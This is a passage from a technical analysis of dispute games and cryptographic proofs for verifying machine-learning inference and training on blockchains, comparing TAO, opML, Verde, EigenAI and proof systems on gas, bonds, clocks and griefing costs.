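| ResNet-152 (images) | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.51–1.05 |
| BERT-large (text) | 11 | 1.98 million | 0.50–1.06 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generation) | 12 | 2.07 million | 0.39–1.24 |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 13 | 2.16 million | 0.46–1.00 |

At the gas price Shoup assumed for BoLD, 2 million gas costs about 0.2 ETH. An unchallenged claim uses about 226,000 gas. The challenger needs to run a forward pass to notice the error, and its computing for the dispute is in addition to that.

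Larger values of N shorten the dispute. For BERT-large, the number of rounds falls from about 11 to three at N = 12. The measured time drops sharply until N reaches about six, then levels off. The measured times exclude network delays. On Ethereum, a round needs at least two blocks, because the challenger must see the claimant's slices before choosing one. Thirteen rounds therefore take at least five minutes, and waiting for blocks is likely to take longer than the computation.

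TAO raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 inputs, but this result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 false alarms a day for a service with a million daily requests. New GPUs or software can also produce differences outside the old thresholds. During normal use, the settings that keep results consistent slow Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%, far less than RepOps. Yao and colleagues explain how to extend TAO to training by first searching for the wrong training step, but they measured only inference.

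### What the referee has to run

opML reduces the referee's work to one instruction. Its first phase finds the disputed operator, and both sides can use GPUs for this. Its second phase translates that operator into instructions for a simple simulated computer and bisects them until the contract can execute the disputed one. The simulated computer has at most 4 GB of memory, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 26 GB, so opML loads each piece of data only when an instruction needs it. The contract also has to check a validity proof that the second phase starts from the state agreed in the first.

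Verde narrows a dispute to a single operator, but checking that operator may still require dozens of megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues leave a smart-contract version for future work, partly because Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. Sending that much data to a contract is also expensive. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), a protocol for manufacturing bids, puts the added cost of a fully contested dispute about 50 MB of data at $432,266. For now, the client or another party with an ordinary computer is a more realistic referee for Verde.

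EigenAI settles a dispute by having each member of a committee rerun the whole request inside secure hardware, rather than searching for the error. The committee then votes on whether the output matches exactly. With 20 members, one dispute would require 20 more inferences.

### Replacing the dispute with a proof

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model in 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute it. A proof covering 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) costs 6.4 cents. Arun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proving a computation cost at least 10,000 times as much as running it, but that figure is out of date for inference.

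The table compares this with other systems. Solberg also gives figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, and the older zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller model, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested DeepProve without a GPU.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB |
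| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | – | 388 s | 183 kB |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s | – |

These systems don't all prove the same thing. FlashProve and zkLLM hide the model's weights, but Sable does not. By default, FlashProve checks only one output token per request. Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so a provider has to serve that version. The most likely next token in Sable's version matches the original model's 86% of the time.

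Sable's proofs are also too large for a contract. The smaller one is almost three times the size of the 50 MB in the $432,266 dispute, and checking it takes 19 seconds on a processor core. Solberg plans to compress this proof with a second one but has built only part of that system.

Proving random samples takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. But proofs can work for commercial models whose weights are secret. Dispute games are harder to use for these models because, as Song points out, somebody other than the provider needs the model to rerun it.

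Proving a whole training run remains impractical. Arun and colleagues cite a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a network with 125 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. A dispute that first isolates the wrong step would need only one such proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a newer proof system for training, handles a 512-token challenge on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in 41 to 59 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, and training changes those weights at every step.

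### Who pays in a single dispute

The table leaves out bonds and gas.

| Computation and design | Claimant | Challenger | Referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, TAO | Divides the model; may have to prove one operator | One forward pass to find the error, then 0.39–1.24 more | Checks one proof, or each committee member runs one operator |
| Inference, opML | Reruns operators, then simulates one | One inference to find the error, then the same work as the claimant | Checks one proof and executes one instruction |
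| Inference, EigenAI | No search to take part in | One inference | Each committee member repeats the inference |
| Inference, full proof with Sable | 41–50 times the original computing time | No search to take part in | 19 seconds on one processor core for 4,096 tokens |
| Training, Verde, N = 20 | Repeats up to 5.3% of the training | The whole training run in advance, then up to 5.3% more | Runs at most one operator |
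| Training, Verde, N = 100 | Repeats up to 1.0% | The whole training run in advance, then up to 1.0% more | Runs at most one operator |

In Verde, being ready for a dispute takes far more computing time than resolving one. With the 67% overhead measured for the 1-billion-parameter model, two trainers together use 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. A dispute with 20 checkpoints adds less than 20% of the computing time of an ordinary run.

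Checking inference costs much less, but somebody has to do it for every claim. Conway and colleagues put the cost at $0.001 for 1,000 tokens from GPT-3.5. To stop validators from skipping the check, opML gives each one a small chance of having to respond to a request, which it can detect only by computing the result. A validator that should have responded but didn't loses a deposit. With a 0.1% chance, a $1 deposit and a $1 transaction fee, this adds about $0.002 per request for each validator, twice the cost of the inference. The deposit should be slightly more than $1, because at $1 the expected penalty of $0.001 only equals what a validator saves by skipping the check.

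## Protecting machine-learning disputes against delay and exhaustion

In a dispute over training, the defender may have to rerun days of work on a large cluster, while the attacker can make up its hashes on a laptop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of dispute method for training as an open research question. The scaling figures below are therefore original calculations, not measurements. They apply Verde's search for the wrong training step to a 90-day run of 8,000 steps, or about 16 minutes per step.

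### Fitting the reruns into a deadline

With 20 checkpoints per level, the first search narrows the dispute to 400 steps, which take 4.5 days to rerun at the original speed. A defender with the OP Stack's 3.5-day clock would run out of time before posting its second set of hashes, even without censorship. With 100 checkpoints, the first rerun covers 80 steps and takes 0.9 days.

A contract cannot tell whether a defender is still computing or being censored by an attacker, so the clock has to allow time for both.

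| | 20 checkpoints | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| All reruns for one dispute | 4.7 days | 0.9 days |
| Clock that also survives a week of censorship | 11.7 days | 7.9 days |
| Longest dispute under BoLD's two-clock limit | 23.5 days | 15.8 days |

A clock of T days that reserves C days to allow for censorship can protect a training run of at most (T − C)(N − 1) days, where N is the number of checkpoints per level. This ignores the few hours needed for transactions. Arbitrum's technical deep dive on BoLD gives 6.4 days as the time for challenging a claim. If six of those days are reserved for censorship, 20 checkpoints protect a run of only 7.6 days. A 90-day run would need 226 checkpoints, which would take up about 22 TB for a model with 8 billion parameters.

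A defender can also save time by privately keeping more checkpoints than the game requires. If it stored 100 checkpoints in a game that requires 20, five clusters could each rerun a fifth of the disputed segment, and the first rerun would take 0.9 days instead of 4.5. If claimants have to post their first-level hashes with the claim, the defender can start the rerun as soon as a rival claim appears.

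### How the cost grows with more disputes

Suppose the attacker posts d false claims that first go wrong at different steps, spread as evenly as possible over the run. If the defender discards its work after each dispute, its computing grows in proportion to d. If it keeps every state it recomputes, it never has to rerun the same stretch twice at the same level. The reruns at level l then take

90 days × min(d / N^l, 1),

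so each level costs at most one full rerun of the training. The table gives the total in cluster-days, meaning days of work for a cluster like the original one.

| False claims | 20 checkpoints, nothing kept | 20 checkpoints, everything kept | 100 checkpoints, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 18 |
| 100 | 474 | 114 | 91 |
| 400 | 1,895 | 185 | 95 |
| 8,000 | 37,890 | 270 | 180 |

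For the 8-billion-parameter model, storing the states after all 8,000 steps would take about 770 TB. The contract can reduce this by requiring all rivals in a segment to post their finer hashes before the defender reruns the segment. The defender can then compare hashes during the rerun and save only the last state before each disagreement.

The cap limits the total work, but the work may still arrive all at once. Rerunning 90 days of training within about 4.5 days takes 20 clusters, whether the game uses 20 checkpoints or 100. Using 100 makes the attack more expensive, because the attacker needs 100 false claims instead of 20 to force a full rerun.

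If the original training run used a cluster of 1,000 GPUs rented at $2 an hour each, it would cost $4.3 million. Reserving one such cluster for Arbitrum's 6.4-day window would cost $307,000, or 7% of the run, even if no dispute followed. Reserving 20 would cost $6.1 million, more than the training. Renting clusters only when a dispute starts is cheaper, but an attacker could book the available hardware first.

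### Finding the step before recomputing anything

Hashing after every training step would add only 1.5% to the 90-day run in this example. Arun and colleagues measured 15 seconds per hash for an 8-billion-parameter model, so hashing all 8,000 steps would take 33 hours. They reject hashing every step for large models because of the overhead, which is too high when steps are short.

A claim could then commit to the state after every step, and the parties could find the disputed step by comparing hashes, without rerunning any training. The defender would rerun at most one 4.5-day segment, to recover the data for the final check. Even 8,000 false claims would require about one full rerun from the defender instead of three. The search would also need only one level, so there would be no extra bonds at lower levels. Hashing would take longer with Verde's full checkpoint format, but the machines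 in a cluster can share the work.

### Choosing a schedule

Suppose 20 false claims each contain an error in a different segment, and the game uses Verde's levels with 20 checkpoints. If the contract processes all the claims at once, as in BoLD, the dispute ends within 23.5 days, but the defender may need 20 clusters.

In a knockout tournament, the defender needs one cluster. The 21 claims take five rounds, so the defender uses at most about 24 cluster-days instead of 95. If each match uses up one 11.7-day clock, the tournament lasts about 59 days.

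Dave keeps the number of simultaneous matches at one, three or seven, as Nehab and colleagues explain, but its many short rounds do not suit slow computations. Every round must be long enough for a whole match. If K demotions eliminate a claim and both sides compute at the same time, a single silent false claim causes a delay of

14 days + K × (computing time for one match).

With the recommended 21 demotions, the delay is 113 days with 20 checkpoints and 33 days with 100. Allowing only two demotions, each with a 3.5-day grace period, reduces the delay to 23.5 days with 20 checkpoints and 15.8 days with 100. A dispute game for machine-learning training should therefore use few, long rounds.

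A client who can rent many clusters and needs the model within a month should hear all claims at once and set bonds high enough to limit the number of claims. A knockout tournament suits a lone trainer who owns one cluster and can wait.

### Bonds that follow the computing cost

The minimum bond in the OP Stack's game depends only on a move's position in the tree, according to Base, and rises towards the bottom. In a training dispute, however, computing costs fall towards the bottom. At the prices above, the first answer takes $216,000 of computing, the second $10,800 and the third $540. If the dispute used the OP Stack's bond for the top of the tree, 0.08 ETH or about $300 at Boundless' valuation, an attacker could force the defender to spend 720 times as much as the attacker risks.

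The contract should instead base each bond on the current price of GPUs and the number of training steps an opponent must rerun to answer the move. For a resource ratio of ten in a single-level game, the bond would be about $2.3 million with 20 checkpoints and $440,000 with 100. The honest trainer must also post this bond, and storing more checkpoints lowers it by far more than the extra disks cost.

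A bond must also cover the harm from delay. Arbitrum argues that starting a dispute should cost the initiator in proportion to what others lose by waiting. A client who loses $100,000 each day without the finished model would lose about $1.2 million over an extra 11.7 days.

### More than two trainers

Arun and colleagues write in a footnote that disputes among more than two trainers can "trivially" be settled by repeating the two-trainer procedure, either one dispute after another or in a tournament. This gives the correct result, since an honest trainer wins each dispute. But with 20 dishonest trainers who each go wrong in a different segment, settling the disputes one after another would occupy the honest trainer's cluster for 95 days.

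Verde also suggests merging trainers who claim the same output. On an open network, this would bring back the attack on Arbitrum's earlier protocol in which a participant loses a dispute on purpose, because an accomplice could respond for the merged group and send false hashes for the earlier checkpoints. This problem doesn't arise in Verde's main case, where a client hires two trainers. An open version would need either a history commitment or a way for honest trainers to respond separately.

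Arun and colleagues suggest BoLD as a possible template for incentives and leave the details to future work. BoLD's bonds would need recalculating, because its designers treat computing as cheap compared with gas. Its repayments are also a problem, because they rely on rerunning the computation outside the contract, and in a training dispute somebody would have to pay for a cluster.

The client also must know that at least one honest trainer can still compute when a dispute begins. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes random tests for rollup validators. The contract occasionally picks a validator, who must supply the two hashes just below the claimed root within a time limit or pay a penalty. Lee finds that penalties below $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of claims can be enough to keep validators checking.

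For training, such a test would show that a trainer had computed the result, but not that the trainer still had its checkpoints or a free cluster. A wrong answer to the test also starts a dispute, so a malicious validator could trigger one by sending two random hashes. Lee models lazy validators and dishonest proposers but not malicious challengers, and assumes the correct side always wins a dispute.

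### Random audits instead of open disputes

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which nobody can open a dispute, so attackers cannot flood it with baseless ones. The system divides a training run into intervals and makes the provider commit to the state at the end of each. A committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals. The designer sets the number of reruns in advance, so an attacker cannot increase it. In the paper's tests, OVIG required 14.3% more computation than unverified training.

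The guarantee is weaker because the committee may miss the interval where the provider cheated. Su and colleagues model only a dishonest provider and assume that most committee members are honest. The only risk they consider for an honest provider is false rejection, which they set at 0.5% per job.

Suppose the audit covers 5% of intervals, the provider earns $5 million, and a backdoor planted in one interval is worth $10 million to it. By their formula, the penalty must exceed

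(0.95 × $10 million) / (0.05 − 0.005) − $5 million = $206 million.

An honest provider would also face that penalty and lose its payment in 0.5% of jobs. The average loss would be $1.06 million per job, more than the profit on a run that costs $4.3 million, so honest providers would turn the job down. Random audits are better at catching a provider who cuts corners throughout the run, because checking almost any interval would reveal it.

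OVIG's longest intervals contain 2,000 steps. In the 90-day run, each committee member would need 22.5 days to rerun one. OVIG is meant for post-training (the further training of an existing model), which usually takes much less than 90 days.

### Inference disputes that cost more than the answer

An answer from a language model may cost a tenth of a cent. A TAO dispute uses about 2 million gas, which costs $400 at Shoup's gas price and $2,000 per ETH, or 400,000 times as much as the answer. An attacker who disputed 100,000 answers would also need as much gas as 11 hours of Ethereum blocks can hold, at 60 million gas per block.

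Posting a claim costs about $45 even if no one challenges it, so a provider has to combine many answers in one claim. The contract should let someone contest a single answer and should still release payment for the rest, so that one challenge doesn't hold up the whole batch.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) puts the typical challenge period for opML at seven days, which is too long for applications that settle immediately. If a trading program acts on a wrong answer at once, a successful challenge can later make the provider pay for the error, but it cannot undo the trade.

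TAO also sets a time limit for each round instead of a chess clock. If every limit had to be long enough to outlast a week of censorship, an attacker could stretch a 13-round dispute over Qwen3-8B to 13 weeks. A chess clock would prevent this. Replacing the blockchain with a trusted coordinator that nobody can censor, which TAO allows, would also prevent it because the time limits could be much shorter.

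### Who pays for a baseless challenge

A blockchain cannot tell a false accusation from a true one without running the dispute, as *Game of Coding* (2026) points out. Systems differ in what they charge the accuser:

| System | Who can start a check | What an unsuccessful challenge costs |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | A trainer whose result differs | Left to future work |
| OVIG | Nobody; a random draw decides | – |
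| TAO | Anyone with a deposit; random audits | The deposit |
| opML | Anyone with a stake | The stake |
| EigenAI | Anyone | No bond specified |
| VeriLLM | A provider whose answer verifiers rejected, once | A fee |

TAO has the most detailed rules. Yao and colleagues give the payoff for challenging a correct answer as

−C − (1 − e) × D,

where C is the challenger's cost, D its deposit and e the rate of false alarms. They require this to be zero or less to deter spam, but that is true even with no deposit. It discourages people who want a profit, not a griefer who accepts a loss. A griefer can also skip most of the computing by choosing slices at random.

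The provider's payoff in the same model leaves out the cost of responding to a challenge. The coordinator freezes the provider's collateral during a dispute, so if the same collateral backs many answers, one baseless challenge could stop the provider from taking new work. The challenger's deposit should at least cover the provider's gas and computing, the committee's fees and the lost use of the frozen collateral. Yao and colleagues test only attacks by a dishonest provider, although they don't assume that challengers are honest.

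A deposit of several hundred dollars would keep a user who received one wrong answer from challenging it. Someone else would have to challenge on the user's behalf, and they will do so only if the penalty for a false answer is large enough to cover the cost of the work.

*Fortytwo* (2025) says that opML challengers forfeit their stake if a dispute proves frivolous. It adds that the AI oracle run by the company ORA has processed millions of inferences without a successful attack. That record provides little evidence about griefing, because a baseless challenge can cause delay and expense even if it fails.

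*VeriLLM* (2025) gives a provider one appeal if verifiers reject its answer. The appeal costs 8 units. A provider who wins gets the fee back and nets a reward of 6, while one who loses nets −10. Accepting the rejection costs 2, so appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. The one-appeal limit stops a provider from repeatedly calling new committees, but the fee still has to cover the second committee's work.

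### Forcing committees to vote

In TAO, the challenger decides whether the last operator goes to a proof or a committee vote. An honest answer lies within the theoretical error limit, so a baseless challenge that reaches this stage normally ends in a vote. Each committee member runs only one operator but has to be available, and TAO pays the members whatever the outcome. If that money comes from user fees, users pay for the votes that an attacker causes.

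*EigenAI* has every committee member repeat the whole inference and rewards them from the stake of a provider who cheated. If the answer was correct, there is no such stake to share, and the paper doesn't explain who pays for the reruns. Its list of adversaries includes dishonest providers and colluding verifiers, but not malicious challengers.

Colluding verifiers can make a baseless challenge profitable. The provider keeps its stake only if at least two-thirds of the committee confirms the answer, so seven dissenters out of 20 are enough to make the provider lose it. If a fifth of all verifiers were malicious, a random committee of 20 would include at least seven of them about 9% of the time. The challenger would then receive a share of an honest provider's stake. A much larger committee would make this unlikely, but would let each baseless challenge occupy more of the network.

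### False alarms that an attacker can search for

An honest provider can fail a check because of its hardware. In tests of *EigenAI*, outputs from A100 and H100 GPUs never matched exactly, and faulty memory changed some results until the developers turned on error correction. If a system compares outputs bit by bit, an honest provider could lose its stake because of one such fault.

TAO tolerates small differences, but its false-alarm rate must be extremely low when answers are cheap. If a challenger spends $400 and receives half the penalty, the penalty must exceed $800 for the challenger to profit. If 5% of answers are checked, no more than one check in 4 million can raise a false alarm if the expected loss from false alarms is to stay below 1% of the price of a $0.001 answer. TAO's test on 1,000 inputs is too small to establish such a low rate.

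An attacker can also look for false alarms by posing as an ordinary user, sending unusual prompts, and rerunning them on the approved GPU whose results differ most from the provider's. The attacker then challenges only the answers whose differences exceed the thresholds. Yao and colleagues measured false alarms on standard datasets, not on prompts chosen to cause them.

Small differences can also change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance. They also recommend calibrating the thresholds for new GPUs or software before providers may use that hardware or software. An auditor should also search for prompts that increase the difference between two honest machines' results, and test the worst ones on every pair of approved GPUs before the contract puts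 any provider's stake at risk.
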